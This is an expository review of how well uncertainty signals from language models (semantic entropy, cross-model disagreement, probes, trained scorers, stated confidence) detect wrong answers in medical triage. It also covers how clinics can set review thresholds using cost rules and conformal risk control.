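Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. The second result is almost true by definition, because answers that never vary have an entropy of zero, and no right answer can score lower. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary but about as many of those that repeat, or slightly more. The models were from 2024, but if the pattern holds, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

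Another model can catch some of them. Of the questions on which one model made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led a larger model from a different developer to repeat the same errors consistently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score with two parts:

- Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
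- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.

The difference between a model's total uncertainty and its self-disagreement is the disagreement that the model's own variation does not explain. For example, two answers could have similarity 1 if they recommend the same triage level and 0 otherwise. A model that always says "routine" then has a self-disagreement of 0. If two of four other models also always say "routine" and two always say "emergency", total uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from disagreement with the other models.

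Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one small model with ten answers from five small models, two from each. A score that combined a model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with other models was better at picking out wrong answers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers showed clearly more disagreement with other models than correct ones did. They call self-disagreement "aleatoric" and disagreement between models "epistemic", but a model's own answers can also vary because it lacks knowledge.

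Comparing several models' answers works best when a question has one right answer, and triage questions often don't. Models can also make the same mistake. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, all six models, when answering freely, rated the asthma patient without test results as less urgent than an emergency. If that was an error, comparing the models would not have revealed it. The method also requires a clinic to send patients' messages to several companies or run several models itself.

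### Classifiers trained to spot errors

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A researcher can record these for thousands of questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression on the final hidden state as a baseline, while Tan and colleagues used a small neural network. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compare probes, including one that uses activations from many layers together and another that measures how much the activations change under small disturbances.

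Once trained, a simple probe adds almost no computation to each answer. Labelling its training data is expensive, however, and the clinic needs access to the model's internals. A probe can detect some repeated errors, as the table shows, but it learns the patterns in its training questions and may work less well on others. Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on repeated errors when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that probes trained on everyday photographs transferred poorly to medical images. A clinic would also have to train a new probe whenever it changed models.

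*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to judge answers from their text, without access to the answering model's internals. This scorer reads the question, the answer and, if available, the answering model's name, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It was trained on 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. On new questions its discrimination score was 0.86, against 0.61 for the models' stated confidence. It averaged 0.81 on answers from thirteen models that were not in its training data, including GPT-6 Astra. A version small enough to run with little compute did about as well as the largest.

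Removing words such as "maybe" from every answer hardly changed the scorer's performance, which suggests that it was not simply detecting those words. Its rankings transferred to other models better than its probabilities did. On four unfamiliar models, the probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, but about 100 labelled answers were enough to reduce this error to 6 to 8 points.

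Triage is harder for any trained classifier. None of the scorer's 20 benchmarks is a triage test, and Hayes and colleagues say the method needs training questions with known right answers. In triage, those answers would have to come from physician panels or patients' later outcomes. If a panel overlooked the missing question about onset, a classifier trained on its answers would miss it too.

### The probability that triage needs

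All these signals estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. When the answer is a diagnosis, a triage service instead needs to know the expected harm of each decision it could make. Suppose two patients each have a 90% chance of a tension headache. The first has a 10% chance of migraine, while the second has an 8% chance of migraine and a 2% chance of a bleed. Confidence in the most likely diagnosis is the same for both, and the entropy hardly differs (0.33 and 0.38 nats). If a missed bleed counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless hospital visit as 1, keeping the second patient at home causes 20 units of harm on average and sending her to hospital causes about 1. She should therefore go to hospital, while the first patient, who has no chance of a bleed, should stay at home.

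The service therefore needs the probability that the patient has a dangerous condition, given what they have said. At these costs, a hospital visit is worthwhile once that probability exceeds about 0.1%.

Repeated sampling is a poor way to estimate a probability as small as 0.5%. If 0.5% of similar patients have a bleed and the model names one exactly that often, a set of ten replies will include a bleed only about 5% of the time. Asking the model directly whether a patient has a disease also has problems. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open-weight models the test results of hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. They took the token probability of "yes" as the chance of disease. It always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so it barely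 distinguished one patient from another. A next-word probability reflects what usually follows in text, which may not match the share of similar patients who have the disease.

The percentages a model writes can be consistent across repeated answers and still be far off. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, from 2023, compared a language model with 553 clinicians. For one patient with possible pneumonia, the middle half of the model's 100 estimates lay between 69% and 78%, while the reference range was 25–42%. The clinicians did worse, with a median of 80%, though in triage overestimating is safer than underestimating.

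A more practical approach may be to have the model list the dangerous conditions that the patient's message has not ruled out, and the question that would rule out each one. Nearly every short message about a headache would leave a bleed on the list, so the system would have to ask about onset before it could reply automatically. For this to work, the model must identify what information is missing, which off-the-shelf models did poorly when given sparse headache histories. Training may help, since *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* found that fine-tuning greatly improved models' recognition of diagnostic uncertainty in patients' notes.

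### When the provider exposes only text

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use any of these signals, but customers of the leading commercial models have fewer options.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra work per message | Available with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short call | Yes |
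| P(True) | Token probabilities | Several answers and one short call | No |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | About ten times the cost | Yes, in the discrete version |
| Agreement between models | Answers from several models | Similar, for ten answers in total | Yes |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none | No |
| External scorer | Text and labelled answers | One pass through a small model | Yes |

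OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request token probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can in some of the cheaper models. Google's newer models may have the same limit. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

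Providers have also removed control over randomness. According to the same OpenAI guide, reasoning models don't support the temperature setting, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. A clinic can still send a message ten times and count the different replies, but the provider chooses the randomness setting. If the provider changed that setting, every entropy score would shift, and a threshold chosen earlier might let through more errors.

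Long reasoning changes what token probabilities measure. When a model replies at once with a triage level, the probability of that token reflects the model's uncertainty about the case. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the same token may be nearly certain because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* predicts that uncertainty will be harder to estimate in reasoning models, since the answer no longer depends on a single prediction. The final answer still provides some information about uncertainty, though. *Know What You Know* (2026) found that in two small models with visible reasoning, entropy in the answer predicted errors better than entropy in the reasoning.

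Much recent research measures uncertainty from a model's reasoning. According to *U-Space*, Self-Certainty and DeepConf use token probabilities to rank or filter whole lines of reasoning, while TokUR makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how its predictions respond. Testoni and Calixto derive an uncertainty signal from the language of a single reasoning trace. Hedges tend to mark uncertain points. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" among the most common words where a model's entropy was highest. But *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that high entropy can mean either useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can mean either a sound conclusion or early commitment to a wrong one.

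If the provider hides both the reasoning and the probabilities, none of these methods works, but the clinic can still compare the final answers from several runs. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to decide which of a model's answers to trust as training data. Each run requires a full round of reasoning, and longer reasoning may make the final answers agree more often, including when they are wrong.

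## How well uncertainty signals pick out wrong medical answers

In tests on medical questions, most uncertainty signals rank wrong answers below right ones more often than chance, and a few do it well. The signals are weakest on errors a model makes consistently and on cases where an important fact is missing, such as the headache call.

### Measures of a signal's quality

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

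ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and answers another 40 with 75% confidence and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

In the formula for the Brier score, the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

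Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (confidence − result)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the score sharply. In this form, lower scores are better.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the usual name for the discrimination score. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

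Suppose a model gives three right answers at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and one wrong answer at 70%. Pairing each right answer with the wrong one gives three pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in two of them, so the AUROC is 0.67.

For a clinic, the most useful measure is the curve of selective risk against coverage. For any confidence threshold t:

coverage = answers with confidence of at least t ÷ all answers

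selective risk = wrong answers with confidence of at least t ÷ answers with confidence of at least t

Lowering the threshold t from its highest value traces the risk-coverage curve. For the same four answers, selective risk is 0% at 50% coverage, 33% at 75% and 25% at 100%.

The table applies these measures to three signals for the same 100 answers, 90 of which are right.

| Signal | Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 50 most confident answers |
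|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% for every answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 5 on average |
| Varied | 98% for 50 answers (1 wrong), 82% for 50 (9 wrong) | 0 | 0.084 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Miscalibrated | 95% for 80 answers (none wrong), 85% for 20 (10 wrong) | 0.11 | 0.077 | 0.94 | 0 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated but picks out wrong answers no better than chance. The miscalibrated signal has the worst ECE, yet the clinic could use it to answer 80 messages automatically without error.

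Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labelled answers, a developer can learn that answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and correct the number. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on general benchmarks, one such correction cut the ECE of models' stated confidence from 0.30 to 0.03 but left its AUROC at 0.61, because it did not change the ranking of the answers. Their trained scorer had a higher ECE, 0.11, but was far better at picking out wrong answers.

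### Exam questions from eleven specialties

In one of the broadest comparisons in medicine, Testoni and Calixto put 1,810 exam-style questions from eleven specialties to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers to each question, did best overall on calibration and discrimination, and worked well even for the smallest model. Most signals that used a single answer did badly on both measures. This supports repeated sampling, which developers had mostly tested outside medicine.

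Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten models, had the highest AUROC, but it was also among the worst calibrated and got only about half the questions right in the six most common specialties. A weak model presumably makes many mistakes that are easy to detect because its answers vary, while a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to tell from its right answers. A high AUROC therefore doesn't make a model the safer choice. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated either. In paediatrics, Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated than DeepSeek-R1-70B, although it was right about 85% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-70B about 89%.

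Results also differed by specialty and by type of question. The most extreme case was speech and language pathology, where all ten models scored between 27% and 35% on four-option questions, compared with 67% to 93% in clinical psychology. Faulty answer keys could explain why models of such different sizes did almost equally badly. A clinic that looked only at an average across specialties would not notice these low scores. A triage service would want separate results for headaches, chest pain and rashes.

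These were complete multiple-choice exam questions, and the main comparison used only open models, none of them close to today's best.

### The most confident answers

AUROC gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight, but a clinic that automates only its safest cases cares mostly about errors among the model's most confident answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them wrong. If the wrong ones are its most and least confident answers, the AUROC is 0.5. If they rank fifth and sixth in confidence, the AUROC is also 0.5, but the clinic can automate the top four answers without an error.

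Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that, in medical imaging, signals with nearly equal AUROC can differ widely in how many answers a hospital could accept unchecked. They tested nine signals on five open models that answered questions about scans, pathology slides and other images. For each signal, they calculated the share of answers that could be accepted with 95% confidence that at most 20% of them were wrong. On the largest of the three benchmarks, a probe named BICR had an AUROC of 0.627 and the average entropy of the answer's tokens had 0.625, but a hospital could accept only 2.1% of answers using BICR, compared with 7.1% using token entropy. On another benchmark, SLAKE, it could accept 7.6% using the signal with the lowest ECE, less than the 11.5% using token probabilities.

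An error rate of 20% is far too high for most medical work. When the researchers lowered the limit to 5%, no answers passed, whichever signal they used.

The percentages above combine five models, which got between 31% and 72% of questions right depending on the benchmark, but a hospital would choose one. Results were better for some individual models. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, the best signal allowed between 48% and 55% of answers through at the 20% limit. Training on medical data also helped. When the researchers trained a new probe on 500 labelled SLAKE questions and used another 500 to set the cut-off, the share of acceptable answers across the five models rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. All five models were small enough for a hospital to run itself, and stronger models would probably do better.

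In the same study, a classifier that saw only the question text, not the image or the answer, ranked answers better than BICR did before medical training. This suggests that a signal can get a respectable AUROC by identifying the kinds of question a model often gets wrong. In triage, such a signal might flag headache questions in general without distinguishing a dangerous reply from a good one.

Hayes and colleagues found that their scorer still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't. Question difficulty can't explain this, because it was the same for every answer to a given question. The text of an answer can therefore contain evidence of an error that its tone doesn't reveal.

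### Missing information

A useful uncertainty signal should indicate more doubt when a patient leaves out the fact that would settle the case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by replacing medical images with unrelated everyday photographs. Some answers stayed the same, so the model had evidently not needed the image to produce them. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, gave these answers lower confidence on the largest benchmark, but none of the trained probes did.

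Removing facts from written questions has a similarly weak effect on models' uncertainty. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made four versions of questions from two medical question banks: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by how many answer options a model had to keep to include the right one 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than removing the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved abstention little.

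Part of the benefit of the extra option is automatic, because a model that must pick a listed answer can abstain only if abstaining is on the list. The added option also gives the model one more candidate to consider. The weak response to missing details is more informative, although GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove, and some questions may have remained answerable without them. GPT-4.1 was an exception, since the option to abstain did not always increase its uncertainty. The study also excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because their token probabilities were unavailable. Still, a triage system that must choose one of four urgency levels should have a fifth option for messages that don't contain enough information, which is easy to add.

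A model given that choice may not use it. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and asked five models to answer and state their confidence. The table shows results for four of the models. An error counts as confident if the model stated at least 80% confidence.

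| Model | Right, original questions | Average confidence, original questions | Confident errors, original questions | Abstained, right option removed | Confident errors, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | 76% |

The fifth model, a small version of Llama 3, abstained on 15.6% of the altered questions. By this measure all the models did badly, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o. But a model's stated confidence can indicate an error even when its choice of answer does not. When GPT-5 chose a wrong answer, it usually stated lower confidence. A clinic that sent every answer with stated confidence below 80% to a person would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong choices on the altered questions, compared with 31%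 of GPT-4o's. It would probably also have sent many right answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

The test is also somewhat unfair, because the altered questions still contained all the clinical facts and only the right answer was missing from the list. A model that had worked out the right answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. The same objection applies to another part of the study, in which the prompt warned that details might be missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the fact that confidence hardly changed as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions were the same as before, so a model was right to ignore the warning.

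Griot and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can identify their own limits. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, virtually none of the models could flag questions that were unanswerable because information was missing, and they answered with full confidence. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite tests of how models revise a judgement when given new facts. Leading models were systematically overconfident and rarely answered that a new fact made no difference. Both results date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

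Patients usually see only the wording of a reply, not a confidence score. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined whether wording reveals errors. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the main subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

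Across both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones, so readers could not tell from the hedging that the model had guessed what the question was about.

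Only 28 of the 142 questions were clinical, so the results are mostly evidence about general knowledge. The instructions to answer concisely may have discouraged hedging, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Still, asking for clarification a third of the time is much better than never asking, and a clinic could treat any request for clarification as a reason to hold back the reply.

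### Patient records and working clinics

Tests on real records give some of the more encouraging results. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to classify outpatient visits by diagnosis, using records from a large European city. They then withheld the answers it was least certain about. With the best uncertainty signal, withholding answers in 40% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 15%.

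No signal was best on every task. The researchers scored each signal on a scale where 0 meant no better than withholding cases at random and 1 meant perfect selection. A signal that measured how unusual a record was compared with the training data scored −0.06 on outpatient diagnoses, slightly worse than random, but did well at choosing which hospital billing codes to withhold. A signal based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off was among the best at predicting deaths in hospital but worse than random on the billing codes. These models were specialised classifiers, not chatbots, but a triage service that reused a signal from another medical task would run the same risk of doing worse than random.

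Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study by Saenz and colleagues (2026) in an online primary-care service designed to work autonomously. The software compared its confidence in each case with a threshold set in advance. In 1,094 encounters above the threshold, its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 96.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% in those below it. Disagreement was therefore about three and a half times as common below the threshold. The threshold also excluded 82.1% of the worst errors, which were diagnoses that turned out to be unrelated to the true one.

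However, the study excluded many difficult cases before the software scored any. It included only encounters about a single clinical issue with a diagnosis definite enough for routine care, which ruled out patients with several unrelated concerns and those with a broad, openly uncertain list of possible diagnoses. Sivanathan and colleagues object that this removed the ambiguous patients whose safety matters most. Their objection is a strong reason not to use 96.3% as an estimate for everyone who contacts a clinic. It is a weaker reason to doubt the uncertainty signal, because openly ambiguous cases might have been easy to flag, and including them could have widened the gap between the two groups.

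A diagnosis that matches a clinician's may still be wrong, since both may overlook the same disease. Of the diagnoses below the threshold, 87% matched the clinician's, so a person reviewing those cases would mostly have confirmed the software's conclusions.

In an American study of virtual urgent care, the software's recommendations were optimal in 77% of cases and the physicians' in 67%, according to Medical Economics' *Are you smarter than an AI algorithm?* (2025). The software made recommendations only when its confidence was high enough, and the researchers included only those visits, so the comparison covered the cases where the software was most likely to do well. The result supports automating high-confidence cases more than it supports the claim that the software is better than physicians in general.

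### Why dangerous errors escape

A signal can have a high AUROC and still miss all of the most dangerous errors. Suppose a model answers 10,000 messages and gets 500 wrong, including ten missed brain bleeds. A signal assigns the ten missed bleeds higher confidence than any right answer, and the other 490 errors lower confidence than any right answer. Its AUROC is 490 ÷ 500, or 0.98, higher than that of any signal in the medical studies above. Any clinic that sent the highest-confidence replies without review would send all ten that missed a bleed.

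This example is extreme, but something like it is plausible. A bleed that sounds like a tension headache may lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time, and semantic entropy missed this kind of error in Tan and colleagues' tests. Hayes and colleagues applied semantic entropy and similar methods to answers from a small Llama model. The methods worked on easy questions with short answers but were close to chance on hard reasoning questions, and drawing more samples did not help. Testoni and Calixto's good results for semantic entropy may therefore depend partly on how hard the questions are for the model.

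An uncertainty signal might detect unusual wording or an obviously rare disease more easily, because the input looks unfamiliar, but developers have few labelled examples to check this with. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of models small enough to run locally deteriorated most on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms. If confidence does not fall too, calibration measured over all patients will barely reflect the problem. Suppose 1% of messages describe a rare condition, and the model is 95% confident on them but right only 45% of the time. Even if it is perfectly calibrated on everything else, these cases add at most half a percentage point to its expected calibration error (ECE).

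An uncertainty signal can also become less reliable when the clinic changes its model. If a clinic accepted GPT-5's answers at a stated confidence of 80% or more, then switched to the cheaper GPT-4o mini and kept the same rule, the table of confident errors suggests that these errors would rise from 3% to 25% of the original exam questions. An upgrade could reduce them just as sharply, but the clinic would have to check new answers to know whether errors had risen or fallen.

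Changes in patients are harder to notice than a change of model, which someone has to install. During a flu epidemic, a model may be right more often than usual when it attributes a headache and fever to flu, while the few patients with meningitis become harder to pick out. Its average calibration could improve while its most dangerous errors get worse. Hayes and colleagues needed only roughly 100 labelled answers to correct much of their scorer's miscalibration on unfamiliar models, but a sample that size would not reveal this problem. If 2% of a clinic's messages are emergencies, a random sample of 100 contains about two.

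## Setting the threshold between an automated answer and human review

An uncertainty score only ranks messages, so someone still has to choose the score at which a nurse takes over from the software. The right choice depends on how much harm an error would do, how much work a review takes and how often the reviewer would catch the error. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, and it is known as the reject option. The machine should leave a character to a person whenever the expected loss from misreading it is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

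### What a review is worth

Chow's rule assigns the same fixed loss to every rejection. A nurse who takes over a message may still miss the emergency, so a triage rule also needs q, the chance that the reviewer catches an emergency the automatic reply would miss. Let p be the chance that the automatic reply misses an emergency, C the loss from a miss, and r the loss from a review.

expected cost of an automatic reply = p × C

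expected cost of a review = r + p × (1 − q) × C

The automatic reply is cheaper when p × q × C < r, or equivalently when p < r ÷ (q × C).

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed emergency counts as a loss of 1,000, and nurses catch 90% of the misses they review. Review then reduces the expected loss when the chance of a miss is above 1 ÷ 900, or about 0.11%. A message with a 0.5% chance of a miss has an expected loss of 5 units if the software answers it and 1.5 if a nurse reviews it, so a nurse should review it. At a 0.05% chance, the expected losses are 0.5 and 1.05, so the software should answer.

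Under this rule, if reviewers catch only half of the misses, the limit rises to 0.2% and the clinic should automate more, even though the automatic replies are no safer than before. A manager could use this to justify cutting review when it would be better to improve it.

The limit also depends on made-up costs. The earlier examples counted a needless hospital visit as 1 unit, and a few minutes of a nurse's time surely costs less. If a review costs a tenth of a unit, the limit falls to 0.011%. A review costs more on a busy night, because each extra message delays the ones behind it, any of which may be an emergency.

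A clinic will have trouble showing that its messages fall below the limit, whatever the exact figure. By the rule of three, it would need to follow up 2,700 messages with scores near the threshold and find no missed emergencies to show that the risk there is under 0.11%. Messages with much safer scores don't help to show this. Suppose the software answers 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 have a 0.01% risk of a miss and 1,000 have a 0.9% risk. The average risk is 0.099%, which looks acceptable, but reviewing the riskier 1,000 would cost 1,000 units and prevent about eight misses, worth 8,000 units.

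### A separate rule for each urgency level

Under-triage does more harm than over-triage, so a clinic needs a different threshold for each urgency level, even if its uncertainty signal works equally well at every level.

The signal may not work equally well either. In their May 2026 study of 300 messages from an online consultation site, Zhou and Li simulated a rule that accepts a level if two models both choose it and otherwise sends the message to a person. Across five pairings of small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 with Llama 3.1 8B, between 32% and 43% of messages went to a person. The table shows how often the models were right when they agreed.

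| Level both models chose | Share right | Messages per pairing | Worst result of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% | 47–75 | An emergency stays at home |
| Scheduled visit | 54–63% | 35–61 | An emergency waits days or weeks |
| Urgent clinician review | 24–27% | 57–66 | An emergency waits up to 48 hours |
| Emergency referral | 45–56% | 18–28 | A needless hospital visit |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama agreed on urgent review for 57 messages and were wrong about 42 of them. Haiku under-triaged only nine emergencies in the whole test, so at least 33 of those 42 patients needed less urgent care than the models recommended. Automating this label would mostly fill clinics with people who could have waited, but it would also delay care for a few patients with emergencies.

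Zhou and Li suggest that a service might accept agreement on self-care automatically, with audits, and keep people reviewing the urgent and emergency labels. This makes sense if the aim is to automate the most accurate label, but an incorrect self-care label also does the most harm, and 98% is well below 99.89%. None of the leading models labelled any of the test's 26 emergencies as self-care or a scheduled visit. This is encouraging, but a model that misses 11% of emergencies in the long run could still have a perfect record on 26 cases. If 2% of a clinic's messages are emergencies, that model would miss an emergency in about 0.2% of all messages, twice the limit in the example.

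Under the cost rule, whether a nurse should review emergency labels depends on what the review costs. The models were wrong about half the time when they gave this label, but each error leads only to a needless visit. If a review costs as much as a visit, nobody should review these cases. If it costs a tenth as much, review is worthwhile, provided it doesn't delay the patient. The software could tell the patient to go to hospital at once, and a nurse could ring a few minutes later to cancel the trip if it was unnecessary.

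The two researchers, not clinicians, decided the correct labels, and they changed 38% of the ones a Claude model had first proposed. Better models would probably agree on the correct label more often, but a clinic would still need to test each label separately.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting thresholds from past cases, with a mathematical guarantee about errors on future ones. It doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. In its usual form, it produces a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Machcha and colleagues used the size of these sets to measure models' uncertainty. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review more than 106 studies that apply conformal prediction to language models.

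A list of possible urgency levels doesn't tell a clinic whether to reply. Conformal risk control, a later extension, is more useful here because it limits the average of any suitable measure of harm. It has four steps:

1. Collect calibration cases, which are past cases with known right answers, from the same stream as the future ones.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. For example, the loss is 1 if the software answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or sends the case to a nurse. The loss must never rise when the threshold gets stricter.
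3. Choose the highest acceptable average loss, α.
4. Add up the losses at each candidate threshold, and pick the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(total loss + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases. The extra 1 stands for the next patient. Nobody knows yet whether the software will be wrong about that patient, so the formula assumes the worst.

Suppose a clinic has 999 calibration messages and accepts an average loss of 1%.

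| Confidence required | Answered automatically | Wrong automatic answers | (Wrong answers + 1) ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 600 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 85% | 700 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 1.7% |

The clinic should require 85% confidence. The software then answers 700 of the 999 messages and nurses read the other 299. If future messages come from the same mix, the chance that the software answers the next message wrongly is at most 1%. That limit holds even if answers given with 85% confidence are right much more or less often than 85% of the time.

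The extra 1 also sets a minimum amount of data. A clinic that wanted a limit of 0.11% would need at least 899 calibration messages, with no missed emergencies among the automatic replies. If 2% of messages were emergencies, the result would depend on about 18 patients.

A poor model can meet a strict error target only by sending nearly everything to a person. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, used conformal risk control to choose which of 14 labels a doctor should consider on a chest X-ray. Their loss was the share of true labels left off the list, and they had 202 calibration images. With a target of 10% to 15%, the list still contained 11.6 of the 14 labels on average. They settled for a target of 45% because the results were most stable around there. The method met that target on new images, leaving out 43% of the true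 labels, but few doctors would accept a target that high.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1% in the example covers all messages, including those that nurses read. Among the 700 automatic replies, 9 are wrong, an error rate of 1.3%. A system that answered only nine messages automatically and got them all wrong would meet the same target. A patient who receives an automatic reply cares about the error rate among such replies, which is called the selective risk. Plain conformal risk control can't limit selective risk directly, because it can rise when the threshold gets stricter. *Act or Defer* describes a related method that limits the share of errors among the patients selected for action and defers the rest.

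The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it may not hold for an individual patient or a particular group. If 50 of the 999 messages came from parents of young babies and all nine errors were among them, the error rate for babies would be 18% and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also averages over the random draw of calibration cases. A clinic that happened to collect an unusually easy set would get a threshold that was too permissive, and the calculation would not reveal the problem.

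The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that the labels don't record. Zhou and Li's labelling guide bases each label on the message text alone and assigns a headache without warning signs to a scheduled visit. Under that guide, advising the woman with the bleed to book an appointment would probably count as right. Calibration on such labels would record no loss for her, however many cases it used. Labelling cases by what later happened to patients would avoid this problem, but a clinic would have to find out those outcomes.

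Finally, the guarantee requires future cases to resemble the calibration cases, and a flu epidemic or a new model can break that assumption. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that retrains its model every week and allows at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. A threshold calibrated on last month's model carries no guarantee for this month's. Their method continuously tests each candidate threshold and uses the most permissive one with enough evidence that it is safe. Under its assumptions, the error rate among released answers stays close to the limit at all times, with a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate.

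This would be very useful in triage, but it requires an automatic check, such as a rule about drug doses, that immediately marks each answer right or wrong, and triage has no such check.

### How much review two recent systems needed

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that looks for 14 findings on chest X-rays. For each finding, it combines the prediction of five image classifiers with several uncertainty signals, including how much the classifiers disagree and how unusual the image is. A small network uses these to estimate the chance of error, and conformal risk control sets the cut-off for accepting the prediction. The target was that at most 5% of cases should be both accepted and wrong.

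The system accepted 91.3% of its predictions and sent 8.7% for review. Wrong accepted predictions made up 3.9% of cases, down from 9.2% when the system accepted everything, and 13 of the 14 findings met the target. A simple confidence threshold that accepted about as many predictions did nearly as well on average, at 4.5%, but only seven findings met the target. Setting a separate, calibrated cut-off for each finding seems to have helped most with the hard findings.

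However, a radiologist would have to look at far more than 8.7% of the X-rays, because the figure is a percentage of predictions and each X-ray has 14 of them. If doubtful predictions occurred independently, about 72% of X-rays would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in difficult images, so the true share is likely lower.

The target also counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. If fewer than 5% of patients have a finding, a program that never reports it will meet the target while missing every case. In triage, where perhaps 2% of messages are emergencies, a program that told everyone to stay at home would meet a 5% limit on errors. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be an emergency, was the only finding that missed the target, at 5.9%.

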